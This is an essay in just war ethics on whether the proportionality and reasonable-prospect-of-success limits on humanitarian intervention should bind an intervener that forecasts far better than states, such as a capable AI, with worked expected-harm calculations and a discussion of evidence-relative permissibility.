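# Proportionality and the chance of success for an intervener that forecasts better than states

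## Two limits on humanitarian intervention and an intervener that forecasts better

Humanitarian intervention is the use of military force by outsiders inside another state, without its government's consent, to stop mass atrocities there. NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo is a standard example. Much of the argument in favour draws on Rwanda in 1994, the standard example of a failure to intervene. Opponents object that force kills people, usually including some of those it is supposed to save, and that strong states can present ordinary aggression as rescue.

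Writers who accept that humanitarian intervention can be right attach conditions to it, and two of those conditions depend on predictions. Proportionality requires that the harm an intervention does not be too great for the relevant good it achieves. A reasonable prospect of success requires that the intervention be likely enough to halt or avert the harm that justifies it. To apply either condition, a government must predict what its troops will bring about and what will happen if they stay at home. Suppose the intervener (whoever uses force or coercion in another society to protect people there) could predict these outcomes far better than any state can, as a very capable AI system might. It is not obvious whether the same two conditions should bind that intervener, or whether they should be looser or stricter.

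### The six criteria

In 1999 and 2000 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked member states how they meant to respond to another Rwanda, or another Srebrenica (the Bosnian town where thousands of civilians died in a massacre in 1995), if they regarded intervention as an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. The Canadian government responded by setting up a panel of twelve under Gareth Evans and Mohamed Sahnoun. The panel's report, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), avoids the phrase "humanitarian intervention". Aid agencies had objected strongly to attaching their word to any military action, and the commissioners also accepted that so approving a word prejudges whether a given war is defensible. They started from a presumption against intervening, which they compared to the doctor's rule of first doing no harm,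 and allowed exceptions under six headings:

1. Right authority: the UN Security Council should authorise the force, with the General Assembly or regional organisations as fallbacks if it fails to act.
2. Just cause: large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing must be under way or "apprehended", a word that also covers killing that has not yet begun.
3. Right intention: the intervener's primary purpose must be to halt or avert human suffering.
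4. Last resort: the intervener must have explored every non-military avenue, and must have reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would not have worked.
5. Proportional means.
6. Reasonable prospects.

Paragraph 4.39 requires proportional means. The scale, duration and intensity of the operation must be the minimum necessary to secure the humanitarian objective. The means must also be proportionate to the ends and to the original provocation, and must affect the target country's political system no more than the purpose strictly requires. Paragraph 4.40 adds that interveners must observe all the rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The commissioners saw a case for holding them to even higher standards, because a rescue is narrower than all-out war.

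Paragraph 4.41 requires an operation to have a reasonable chance of success, which means halting or averting the atrocities that prompted it. Overthrowing a government or winning battles does not count in itself. The paragraph also rules out force if its consequences are likely to be worse than those of doing nothing, particularly if a limited rescue would set off a larger war. The Commission accepted that some people cannot be rescued without unacceptable consequences.

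The commissioners' "proportional means" criterion is mostly a demand for minimum force, which philosophers usually treat as part of necessity, close to last resort. Philosophers use "proportionality" to mean weighing harm against good. The commissioners cover that partly with the word "commensurate" and partly under reasonable prospects, where they compare intervention with inaction.

Suppose a militia is driving people out of villages in a border province and a neighbouring government is considering sending 5,000 troops. Under 4.39 the government has to predict whether 2,000 would be enough. Under 4.41 it has to predict how likely the 5,000 are to stop the expulsions, how many people the fighting will kill, whether the militia's foreign patron will join in, and what the militia would do if nobody came. Once the troops go in, nobody can observe what the militia would have done without them.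 The Commission raised similar questions about Kosovo, asking whether NATO's campaign had worsened the abuses it was meant to end, or whether Kosovo would otherwise have suffered a long civil war or even genocidal slaughter. The Commission did not quantify a "reasonable" chance. It also declined to quantify "large scale", expecting that most cases would not produce major disagreement.

Just war theory, the moral tradition behind these criteria, separates the decision to use force (*jus ad bellum*) from the conduct of the fighting (*jus in bello*), and it has a proportionality test for each. The first test compares the harm of the whole war with its good, while the second compares the harm of a single attack, especially to civilians, with its military benefit. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) quotes the legal test for an attack, which refers to the "concrete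 and direct military advantage anticipated". A justified war can therefore contain unjustified attacks. Reasonable prospect of success normally appears only among the criteria for resort to war. Better foresight would help an officer choosing targets as well as a cabinet deciding whether to send the army, but the two limits discussed here apply to the cabinet's decision.

### Where the two conditions come from

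Proportionality and chance of success are both later additions to the just war tradition. Faraco (2025), in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War*, lists the three requirements that Thomas Aquinas set in the thirteenth century as legitimate authority, just cause and right intention, none of which concerns the odds of winning.

Spanish theologians of the sixteenth century gave more attention to consequences. In *The Second Relectio*, his lecture on the law of war, Francisco de Vitoria held that not every degree of wrong is enough to justify war. This is an early form of proportionality, since it requires the injury to be grave enough for so destructive a remedy. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit who lectured on war in the 1580s, kept authority and just cause as requirements. According to Faraco, his third requirement was due manner and proportion at the beginning of the war, in its prosecution and in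 victory.

Scholars disagree about who first required a prospect of winning. Some credit Cajetan, an Italian cardinal who died in 1534 and who wanted moral certainty that the just side would prevail. *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War*, an essay in Political Theology, follows an article by Rob McLaughlin in crediting Vitoria and Suárez. The essay also cites Gregory Reichberg's explanation that theologians wanted to keep a war that began justly from becoming long, vengeful and futile, because such a fight would offend against charity.

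According to Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *The Ethics of War. Part II*, Suárez thought that a state could fight for an ally, or for a foreign people under severe repression, only when success was prudently assured. A state resisting an invader could fight on much worse odds, because it had so much more to lose from defeat. Humanitarian intervention has therefore faced the strict version of the condition from early on. Suárez worried that a reckless rescuer would waste its own soldiers' lives and its own nation's resources, whereas the Commission worried chiefly about the people the rescue was for. An intervener that sent machines and risked none of its own citizens would avoid much of Suárez's objection, but the Commission's would still apply in full.

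Some present-day writers would drop the success condition altogether. *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* questions its moral value, particularly for states defending themselves, and also objects on practical grounds. People know so little about what determines the outcome and length of wars that a scientific-sounding principle may distort a judgement that is really an art. *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion* (2011) defends the condition but would tighten it, by replacing "hope" or "chance" with "probability" and by raising the standard of evidence. Both papers treat forecasting as a weak point. A much better forecaster would remove most of the practical objection, and it could meet a standard of evidence that governments struggle to meet.

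A pessimistic forecast can make a war fail a standard test of justice even when most people think the war is plainly just. Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars* recalls that in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine did not seem to have a foreseeable prospect of success, so its resistance would not have met the traditional criteria. On Suárez's view, Ukraine deserved a lower bar because it was defending itself.

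### What it means to forecast well

These conditions need probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance that 5,000 troops will stop the expulsions. A single such forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Skill can be judged over many forecasts, and it has two parts, so a forecaster can have one without the other.

In a hypothetical case, twenty political crises occur over a period of years, and mass killing follows in eight of them. For every crisis, three forecasters each gave a probability of mass killing in advance.

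| Forecaster | Probabilities given | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for all twenty | Killing in 8 of 20 | 0.24 |
| B | 70% for ten crises, 10% for the other ten | Killing in 7 of the first ten and 1 of the other ten | 0.15 |
| C | 100% for the ten that B put at 70%, 0% for the rest | As for B | 0.20 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because A said 40% and killing followed 40% of the time. But A is no help to anyone deciding where to send troops, because A cannot tell a likely case from an unlikely one. B is just as well calibrated and can tell them apart. C sorts the crises exactly as B does but is overconfident, stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the results bear out. A government that trusted C would have regarded ten massacres as certain when only seven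 of them happened, and would have ignored a crisis in which an eighth occurred.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines all of this into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For B the gap was 0.3 in seven cases, 0.7 in three, 0.1 in nine and 0.9 in one. The squares add up to 3.0, and dividing by twenty gives 0.15. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

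C has a better Brier score than A, although C was certain and wrong four times. So a good Brier score does not guarantee that a forecaster's probabilities can be taken at face value, which matters when someone compares a stated probability with a threshold. A government asking whether its chance of success is "reasonable" needs a forecaster that is calibrated, so that it can trust the figure, and that can tell cases apart, so that the figure is specific to the crisis at hand.

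### The imagined intervener

The hypothetical intervener considered here forecasts as B does, but far better, and its forecasts cover the full consequences of sending troops or not sending them. In every other respect it resembles a conscientious state. It means well and has only the soldiers, aircraft, money and diplomats that a government could muster.

The assumption of good will excludes an intervener with excellent foresight and bad motives, which would be dangerous but raises few hard questions. Good will here must include the willingness to act. According to the Commission's account of Rwanda, UN staff and some of the Council's permanent members knew about the plan for genocide. UN troops were already in the country, though too few at first, and there were credible ways to prevent the slaughter or at least reduce it. The Council refused to act, and better forecasting would have added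 little.

Holding the intervener's power fixed needs more justification, because people who imagine a very capable AI are likely to imagine it as powerful as well as far-sighted. Paragraph 4.42 shows why power and foresight must be considered separately. The Commission conceded there that its condition on prospects would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if the intervention met every other condition, because it is hard to imagine such action avoiding a major conflict or achieving its aim. It said the same of other major powers. It acknowledged that this raises the question of double standards, but replied that being unable to intervene in every case is no reason never to intervene.

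In these cases, the intervention fails because the target is too strong. A perfect forecaster with a state's means would face the same armies and nuclear weapons, and would only be more certain of failing. A vastly stronger intervener might succeed, and so satisfy the condition, with ordinary foresight. If the imagined intervener had both advantages and met the condition where states fail to, we couldn't tell which advantage was responsible. Foresight and strength can't be separated perfectly, since an intervener that knows which road the militia will take can block it with a small force. But that is a better use of the same means, so it is fair to count it as an effect of foresight.

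Some of the six criteria do not depend on forecasts. *Proportionality and Necessity* states that a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause, and forecasting excellent results does not give anyone authority to wage war. It is harder to settle how better forecasting affects the two conditions that do depend on forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a "reasonable" chance of success means at least 60%. The neighbouring government's staff give the plan to protect the villages a 50% chance, so the government holds back. The better forecaster gives the same plan an 80% chance, so it may go ahead. For another plan, the staff estimate 70% and the better forecaster 20%. In both cases the better forecast changes the verdict, while the threshold stays at 60%.

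The limit itself would change only if 60% were the right threshold for states but the wrong one for this intervener. That is possible, since the Commission grouped the two conditions among its "precautionary" criteria, and precaution is partly an allowance for error, which a forecaster that seldom errs needs less. But a threshold may also have reasons unrelated to error. People will die in an operation that has a 40% chance of failing, even if the intervener knows that the figure is exactly 40%. Whether better forecasting changes the limits or only the verdicts depends on how much of each condition is an allowance for bad forecasting.

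## How proportionality and the chance of success are worked out

To find out how much of the two conditions is an allowance for bad forecasting, we can apply them to a case where nobody doubts the figures and see which limits remain. Philosophers mostly discuss proportionality this way already. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, Jeff McMahan (2016) points out that the harm a war would prevent could mean the most likely amount, the amount its leaders intend, the actual amount, or the average of all possible amounts weighted by probability. He does not choose among these, and follows custom by writing as if everyone knew what harms the war would inflict and prevent. Much of the theory therefore already describes a perfect forecaster's choice, and it still sets demanding limits. The calculations below use the probability-weighted average, because a forecaster can be far better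 than any state and still be uncertain.

### Which goods and harms count

Some good effects of a war do not help to justify it. Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, imagines a war that would lift the world economy out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. He thinks this benefit could not make a disproportionate war proportionate. The benefits that do count are mainly those in the just cause itself, such as stopping a massacre. Most versions of just war theory add some "conditional" causes, which cannot justify starting a war but count as benefits once another cause does. Hurka lists three: disarming the aggressor, deterring future aggressors, and ending wrongs that are serious but not serious enough to justify war alone. He thinks most people would have rejected a war fought only to free Afghan women from the Taliban, but once the Taliban had harboured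 terrorists, many people counted ending that oppression as a relevant benefit of the 2001 war.

Economic benefits may count in favour of an intervention when they come from achieving the just cause, but not when they come only from the means used. For example, if an intervention drives out a militia that is attacking villages in a border province, a revival of trade might count if it happens because the militia has gone, but not if it happens because a foreign army is spending money in the local markets.

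The limits on which harms count are much looser than the limits on benefits. Hurka thinks nearly every type of harm counts, including economic damage and the loss of great art, whether or not it comes from the just cause. An intervener that could see further into the future would therefore have to count almost all the extra harms it foresaw, but only some of the extra benefits.

Both sides of the comparison also need a baseline. In Hurka's example, a war to remove a dictator kills 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would have killed 100,000, so the war saves a net 90,000. Hurka compares the war with the least beneficial morally permitted alternative. If the baseline were whatever the intervening state would otherwise have done, a state planning a worse crime could justify almost any war. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, thinks that even Hurka's baseline depends on irrelevant facts about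 the state's other plans. He counts only the effects that the war causes, including the harm it stops other people from causing, and treats the good the state could have done elsewhere with the same money as a separate question. For a rescue, both views usually compare the war with what the militia would do if nobody intervened.

Harm to the militia's own members is judged separately. McMahan says that people who pose an unjust threat can become liable to harm, meaning that they forfeit their right against it, up to a limit. Narrow proportionality is the rule against exceeding that limit. Killing someone to prevent a vicious pinch exceeds it, but killing a torturer when nothing else will stop the torture does not, even though death is the greater harm. Wide proportionality covers people who are not liable to the harm. A rescuer may harm them only as the lesser evil, which requires the harm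 prevented to be substantially greater than the harm inflicted.

Traditional just war theory ignores narrow proportionality in war because it treats every enemy soldier as liable to be killed at any time. McMahan disagrees. Britain killed 650 Argentine combatants to keep the Falkland Islands, which had 1,800 inhabitants. He accepts that those combatants may have been liable to be killed, but thinks it reasonable to believe that killing another 100,000 would have been disproportionate. A rescuer fighting a militia full of conscripted teenagers would also have to consider whether killing many of them was disproportionate. The example below counts only the deaths of civilians who are not liable to any harm and leaves out the militia's losses.

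### Harm done and harm allowed

Suppose a rescue would kill 1,000 bystanders and save 1,001 villagers. It would be proportionate if every life counted equally, but most just war theorists would reject it, because the intervener would be killing the bystanders, whereas by staying out it would only be failing to save the villagers. According to Hurka, moral views of this kind distinguish causing harm from allowing it, and intending harm, as an end or as a means, from merely foreseeing it. Just war theory almost always forbids the intended killing of civilians, and it is about such killing that people say taking one innocent life could be right only to save a hundred or a thousand. Killing that an army foresees but does not intend, such as the deaths of people who live beside a barracks, is given a smaller extra weight.

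Hurka finds that weight in how people trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. During the Kosovo campaign NATO kept its planes above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire, and its bombing was less accurate as a result. Suppose that an army's own soldiers and the civilians on the other side count about equally. The army may then choose to save n + 1 of its soldiers instead of saving n of those civilians. But to justify killing n civilians, it must save rather more than n + 1 soldiers. (An intervener that sent only machines would have no soldiers' lives to put on the scale at all.)

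The harm weight, k, is how many times more a harm the intervener causes counts than a harm it fails to prevent. Hurka gives no figure for k and doubts that judgements of proportionality can ever be fully precise. If k = 1, the intervener only compares numbers of deaths. McMahan's demand for a substantially greater benefit implies a k well above 1 for bystanders. He bases the extra weight on the victims' right not to be harmed, which they keep even though the rescuer overrides it. Better forecasting does not weaken that right, and neither McMahan nor Hurka bases the extra weight on the risk of error.

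### A worked example

Suppose the militia is killing villagers and an outside government knows the following.

- If the rescue succeeds, 8,000 villagers live who would otherwise have died.
- The intervener's own operations kill 1,000 civilians whether the rescue succeeds or fails.
- If the rescue fails, another 4,000 civilians die in wider fighting and reprisals.

Let p be the chance of success. The expected number of people saved is 8,000p, and the expected number of deaths the intervention causes is 1,000 + 4,000(1 − p). Each of those deaths counts k times, so the intervention is proportionate if

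8,000p ≥ k(1,000 + 4,000(1 − p)).

With k = 1 this becomes 12,000p ≥ 5,000, so p must be at least about 42%. With k = 2 it becomes 16,000p ≥ 10,000, so p must be at least 62.5%.

| Harm weight k | Lowest chance of success that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 42% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | about 83% |
| 8 | 100% |

If k is above 8, even a rescue that is certain to succeed is wrong, because the 1,000 deaths then outweigh the 8,000 lives saved. These thresholds make no allowance for error, so a government and a far better forecaster would face the same threshold if they agreed on k.

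The table doesn't show which k is right when the intervener kills some of the people it came to save. McMahan suggests that if the victims and the beneficiaries are the same people, a benefit of equal size may be enough to offset the harm. In one sense they are never the same, because a villager killed by a stray shell gets nothing out of the rescue. But before the troops arrive nobody knows which villagers will die, and each can ask whether a rescue would lower her own risk. Suppose 20,000 villagers are equally exposed. Without a rescue 8,000 of them die, which is a 40% risk for each. A successful rescue reduces the deaths to 1,000, or 5%, and a failed one raises them to 13,000, or 65%. The rescue lowers every villager's risk if p is above about 42%, which is the same threshold as for k = 1.

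This is a good argument for a harm weight near 1, but only for deaths among the people the rescue is meant to save. Deaths among farmers across the border, whom the militia never threatened, still get the higher weight. If those farmers made up a quarter of the dead, and only their deaths counted double, the average weight would be 1.25 and the rescue would need about a 48% chance of success.

The argument for k = 1 also depends on nobody knowing who will die. If a forecaster knows that the bombing will kill people in one valley and save people in the next, it can't tell those in the first valley that the rescue improves their odds, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Better foresight could therefore raise the harm weight, if the weight is low only because nobody knows who will die.

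The formula counts the 4,000 deaths that follow a failure as the intervener's doing, but this is disputed because the militia might commit all of the killings in revenge. When Iraqi troops retreated into the city of Nasiriyah in 2003, the commander of an American artillery battalion held them responsible for any civilians who died there. Hurka finds no decisive argument either way. People must act in the world as it is, and an act that will get civilians killed does so whoever kills them. Yet it seems perverse that an enemy should gain protection by being more vicious. If the 4,000 counted once and the intervener's own 1,000 still counted double, the rescue would need a 50% chance of success instead of 62.5%.

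### Is the success condition redundant?

The example has no separate rule about success, but uses the chance of success in the proportionality calculation to work out the minimum chance required. Hurka concludes that proportionality can absorb the success condition, because the destruction in a hopeless war is out of proportion to its expected benefits. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff would cut the traditional list further, keeping only just cause, right intention and proportionality. According to Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, Steinhoff thinks the other criteria, including reasonable prospects of success, are redundant because they reduce to judgements of proportionality.

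On this view, nobody has managed to say what a "reasonable" chance of success is because the minimum depends on the stakes, so any fixed percentage would be wrong for most cases. If the intervener's operations would kill 100 people instead of 1,000, and failure would cause no further deaths, the rescue would pass with a 1.25% chance of success at k = 1, or 2.5% at k = 2.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) gives an extreme case in *The probability of success condition for a just war*. A regional branch of one country's army is committing genocide against a minority, and a neighbouring country has a single unreliable missile. The missile has a 1% chance of hitting the branch's headquarters, in which case the government will surrender and the genocide will end. It has a 99% chance of exploding unseen in coastal waters, after which the neighbour can withdraw its declaration of war and nobody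 is worse off. Pruss thinks the shot is justified. He would drop the success condition as a requirement and keep it only as a rule of thumb, since in typical wars a low chance of success also makes the expected harm too great.

Pruss's example shows that a low chance of success is not wrong in itself, but because his failed shot harms nobody, it doesn't show that proportionality handles every such case correctly. Suppose instead that an outside army would certainly kill 5,000 civilians and would have a 1% chance of saving a million people. The expected number saved is 10,000, so the intervention passes the proportionality test for any harm weight up to 2. Yet 99 times in 100 the army would kill 5,000 people and save no one. Anyone who accepts Steinhoff's view has to approve of this or explain why those deaths should get a weight above 2. If the intervention seems plainly wrong, that is a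 reason to keep a separate success condition.

Pattison keeps the condition for practical reasons. He agrees that every criterion, even just cause, ultimately reduces to proportionality. But he imagines advising South Africa's president on whether to intervene to protect the Tigrayan people in Ethiopia, and telling the president to make sure that the war is proportionate would be no help. The separate criteria work as indicators for leaders who cannot measure proportionality accurately. They also give critics specific points to challenge, since a government that wants a war can always claim that it is proportionate. An intervener that could measure proportionality accurately would have little use for the indicators, but its critics would still need them.

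Frances Harbour defends the condition mainly on grounds of evidence and responsibility. Buzar (2024), in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, explains that Harbour considers mere hope too weak a test because there is some hope in almost any situation. A storm in 1588 greatly changed the Spanish Armada's chances against England, but the British could not have planned on another storm if Germany had invaded in 1940. Harbour also wants leaders to accept moral responsibility for the harm a possible failure would cause. In the worked example, they would have to answer for the 4,000 deaths as a distinct prospect, and not only as part of an average. Steinhoff's sum includes those deaths, but an expected total makes them easy to overlook.

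Suzanne Uniacke, replying to Steinhoff, objects more directly to merging the conditions. She imagines someone who must break a car window to free children suffering from heat exhaustion, and who has a screwdriver and another person's valuable antique war club. Whether the screwdriver will break the glass in time is a prediction, while whether saving the children is worth damaging the club is a judgement of value. Steinhoff calls a means that is too unreliable "thus disproportionate", and Uniacke answers that reliability isn't a relation of proportionality. She is criticising his treatment of necessity, but the same distinction applies to success. In the formula, p is a prediction and k is a value, so superior forecasting gives an intervener authority about p at most. If the intervener reported only that an operation was "proportionate", nobody could tell whether that verdict came from its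 forecasts or its values.

Daniel Statman denies that proportionality is a moral limit on defensive war. *The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025) argues that states would ignore such a rule, that obeying it would seriously weaken deterrence, and that the difficulties of judging proportionality before a war seem insurmountable. If he is right, defensive wars have no proportionality requirement for the success condition to be part of. His argument applies poorly to rescue. Statman thinks all states benefit from agreeing to exempt one another's defensive wars, but villagers gain nothing obvious from exempting an outsider that may bomb them. His point about prediction would also be weaker for an intervener that predicted well.

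### Hopeless defence and hopeless rescue

Ukraine's resistance in 2022, which looked hopeless at first, is the hardest recent case for the success condition. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) takes a "reasonable" chance of success to mean roughly one that is "not very low". He recognises that the condition can look ugly, because if a weak country may not resist a strong one, then the stronger the aggressor, the less acceptable it is to resist, which comes close to the view that might is right.

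Lang still thinks that the condition makes sense in war, because of who is put at risk. A person who fights back against a stronger attacker risks mainly himself, and onlookers admire his courage. Soldiers fight under orders, and their lives matter as much as anyone else's, so their leaders may not sacrifice them in fighting that is simply futile. Civilians die too, probably in greater numbers when the odds are impossible. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, also thinks that the condition applies to war and not to personal self-defence, and traces the difference to political authority and responsibility. Lang concludes that Ukraine had a principled reason to resist, and that fighting against the odds did not make its resistance wrong from the start. But political independence can't make up for every other sort of loss, and Ukraine's government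 faces hard decisions as expected losses grow.

Philosophers have offered several explanations of why a victim may fight even with no chance of success. Each must answer the worry that it permits too much.

Statman's earlier work addresses the problem that requiring a chance of success would oblige victims who expect to lose to surrender. He answers that resistance can succeed by protecting the victim's honour even when it fails to protect her body. *Honorable Survivors* applies this to Helen Frowe's example of a woman who cannot stop a rapist but breaks his wrist while resisting, and reports Joseph Bowen's objection that appeals to honour permit too much. Øverland (2011), in *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, relies instead on the attacker's guilt, which reduces his claim to protection from harm. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes Uniacke's view of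 a minimum condition, that force can't count as self-defence unless the person using it believes it can fend off the threat to some extent.

Very little of this applies to a rescuer. Honour belongs to the victim, and an outside army does not defend a villager's honour by getting her killed in a failed operation. The attackers' guilt does still count, so the rescuer may harm the militia even in a doomed attempt. But Øverland notes that taking up arms normally also kills innocent and barely culpable people, and that killing them usually requires a likelihood of success. Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, thinks that a government that brings the destruction of a hopeless war on its own state is suicidal and imprudent, while one that imposes it on another state is homicidal and unjust. Buzar thinks that the success condition lapses when a state's survival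 is at stake, but only in defensive wars, so a rescuer can't claim that exception either.

Two of the defender's reasons also apply in part to an intervener. The first is consent. Lawfare's essay raises the question of why a population that wants to fight on should not be free to decide for itself, and Lang gives some weight to popular support, so long as ordinary citizens know the odds. The villagers could likewise agree to a risky rescue, though not on behalf of the farmers across the border. Consulting people under a militia's control would be difficult, but a better forecaster could at least tell them truthfully what they were agreeing to.

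The other reason is that some victims have little left to lose. Lang allows a hopeless fight that will predictably end in mass slaughter only if the victims suspect that they face enslavement or mass killing anyway. If the militia already intends to kill everyone it can reach, a failed rescue cannot provoke it into killing 4,000 more. Without those deaths, the required chance of success falls to 12.5% at k = 1 and 25% at k = 2. A rescuer may therefore act on a lower chance of success when the victims' situation is desperate, without needing a special exemption from the limits.

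### What counts as success

Ukraine's defenders also reply that it had good prospects all along if success is defined correctly. An essay in Public Discourse (2023) calls both "reasonable hope" and "success" murky, and argues that Ukraine had already succeeded by surviving. Lawfare's essay suggests that a stalemate, a weakened aggressor or preserving most of a country's autonomy could count as success, but warns that the term might become a catch-all that people apply with hindsight.

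McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion* gives the usual definition of success, which is achieving the just cause. This is quite strict for a rescuer. Weakening Russia can be a success for Ukraine because Ukraine still exists to benefit, but weakening a militia after it has killed the villagers does not rescue them. The intervention commission defines success as halting or averting the atrocities, so a noble attempt that does neither does not count.

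It leaves open how long the halt must last. In Sierra Leone, as Eckert recounts, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had come within twenty kilometres of the capital by 1995. That April the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, which secured the capital and helped win back the mineral areas. The rebels had to negotiate, and in November 1996 they signed a peace agreement that required the company to leave. By May 1997 the civilian government had fallen, and the new rulers soon sided with the rebels. The government had hired help against its own rebels, so this was not a humanitarian intervention. But the operation was successful at the end of 1996 and much less so six months later, so a forecaster would have needed to know which date mattered before giving a probability.

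Partial success causes a similar problem in the worked example. Suppose a better forecaster sees three possible outcomes, and the intervener kills 1,000 people in each.

| Outcome | Chance | Villagers saved | Further deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The killing stops | 30% | 8,000 | 0 |
| Some villages get protection | 40% | 3,000 | 0 |
| The rescue fails | 30% | 0 | 4,000 |

The intervention is expected to save 2,400 + 1,200 = 3,600 people and cause 1,000 + 1,200 = 2,200 deaths. The plan passes at k = 1 but fails at k = 2, where the deaths count as 4,400.

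Suppose that a government reduces this to a single chance of success and applies the earlier thresholds. If only a complete halt is a success, the chance is 30%, below the 42% needed at k = 1, and the government wrongly rejects the plan. If partial protection is also a success, the chance is 70%, above the 62.5% needed at k = 2, and the government wrongly accepts it. A forecaster that could give a probability for each outcome could do the sum without defining success, though a separate success condition would still need a definition.

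### Three readings of "reasonable"

The word "reasonable" in "a reasonable prospect of success" can mean three things, and a better forecaster would be in a different position under each.

A "reasonable chance" can mean whatever chance the proportionality calculation requires. This reading suits Hurka, Steinhoff and Pruss. The limit is then the same for a better forecaster as for a government, and only their verdicts differ. The forecaster could fire Pruss's missile at a 1% chance of success, and it would have to refuse to intervene in the worked example at an 80% chance if k were 4. The Commission's paragraph 4.41 counts somewhat against this reading, because it separately bans force that is likely to do worse than inaction, which is roughly the calculation with k = 1. If the requirement of a reasonable chance meant the same thing, the paragraph would state one rule twice, though Pattison's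 argument shows why a drafter might want the overlap.

"Reasonable" can also include a safety margin for error. Suppose that k = 2 and that when a government's staff estimate a 75% chance of success, their plans succeed only 62.5% of the time. The true break-even point is then 62.5%, so the government should insist on an estimate of 75%. A calibrated intervener could act on its own estimate of 62.5%. Its threshold is 12.5 points lower, and better forecasting cannot lower it further.

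How much of the margin a better forecaster could drop depends on which errors the margin guards against. Tomasz M., commenting on Pruss's post, argued that the success condition may be crucial when people do not know all the consequences of a failed war. A failed shot may well be harmless, but nobody can be sure how the enemy will respond. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting whether operations succeed might still know little about what follows when they fail, and it should keep the part of the margin that covers this. It should also keep any part that guards against dishonest leaders, since outsiders may be unable to confirm that it is honest.

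On the last reading, "reasonable" expresses a duty not to expose people to futile harm. Lang's argument about soldiers under orders and Uniacke's about political responsibility both support this reading, as does the thought that it is wrong to kill 5,000 people for a 1% chance of saving a million. Better forecasting would not relax this duty. The 5,000 are no better off if the intervener knew the chance was exactly 1% than if a government had guessed it was between zero and 10%, though the government might have an excuse that the better forecaster lacks.

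This duty allows Pruss's shot, which exposes nobody to harm if it misses. If Lang's "not very low" is the right standard, the duty also adds nothing to the worked example, where intervening is already disproportionate unless the chance of success is at least 42%. It matters when the chance of success is small but the number of lives at stake is so large that their product can outweigh thousands of certain deaths. An intervener that foresaw distant and very large consequences would find more of these cases than governments do, so it would need the duty more.

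## Whose evidence decides whether an intervention is permissible

The calculations so far used one figure for the chance of success, as if everyone agreed on it. Suppose in the worked example a government's staff put the chance at 50%, while a very capable AI with the same number of troops puts it at 90%. Both accept a harm weight of 2, so the rescue needs at least a 62.5% chance of success to be proportionate. On the staff's figure, it would save an expected 4,000 villagers and cause 3,000 deaths, which count as 6,000, so it is disproportionate. On the AI's figure, it would save 7,200 and cause 1,400 deaths, which count as 2,800, so it is easily proportionate. Whether the AI may send the troops depends on which figure the calculation should use.

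### Three senses of "permissible"

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several senses when people act without knowing all the facts. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, suppose that the agent holds the beliefs that the available evidence gives her decisive reason to hold, and that they are true. The act is wrong in this sense if it would then be wrong in the ordinary one. An act is permissible in a given sense if it is not wrong in that sense.

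Suppose a president ignores his staff's estimate that a rescue has a 50% chance of success, feels certain it will succeed, and launches it. It succeeds, saving 8,000 people and killing 1,000. His act was permissible relative to his beliefs and relative to the facts, but wrong relative to his evidence, because 50% is below the 62.5% threshold. If the rescue had failed, it would have been wrong relative to the facts as well. The threshold matters only when the outcome is uncertain. Relative to the facts, the rescue either succeeds and is proportionate or fails and is not. As an accurate forecaster's probabilities get closer to 0% or 100%, the evidence-relative answer matches the fact-relative one more often.

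Parfit wanted to keep all these senses. Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that a conscientious person needs a single answer. In one of his cases, a doctor, Jill, believes that drug B is best for her patient, but her evidence favours C, and A is in fact best. If an adviser tells her that she ought to give A objectively, B subjectively and C prospectively (on the evidence), she still doesn't know which drug to give. Zimmerman thinks that only one "ought" counts, and that it depends on the evidence.

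### The doctor and the three drugs

The best-known argument for the evidence-relative answer uses a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Kiesewetter (2011) quotes in full in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. Jill has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson gives no numbers, but Littlejohn, in *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of Zimmerman's book, uses a version that adds payoffs and calls the safe drug B.

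| Choice | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | +50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Drug C | −100 | +50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is in fact the cure. If what Jill ought to do depends only on the facts, she ought to give A and would act wrongly by giving B. But almost everyone thinks she ought to give B, because on her evidence A has an even chance of killing a man with a skin complaint.

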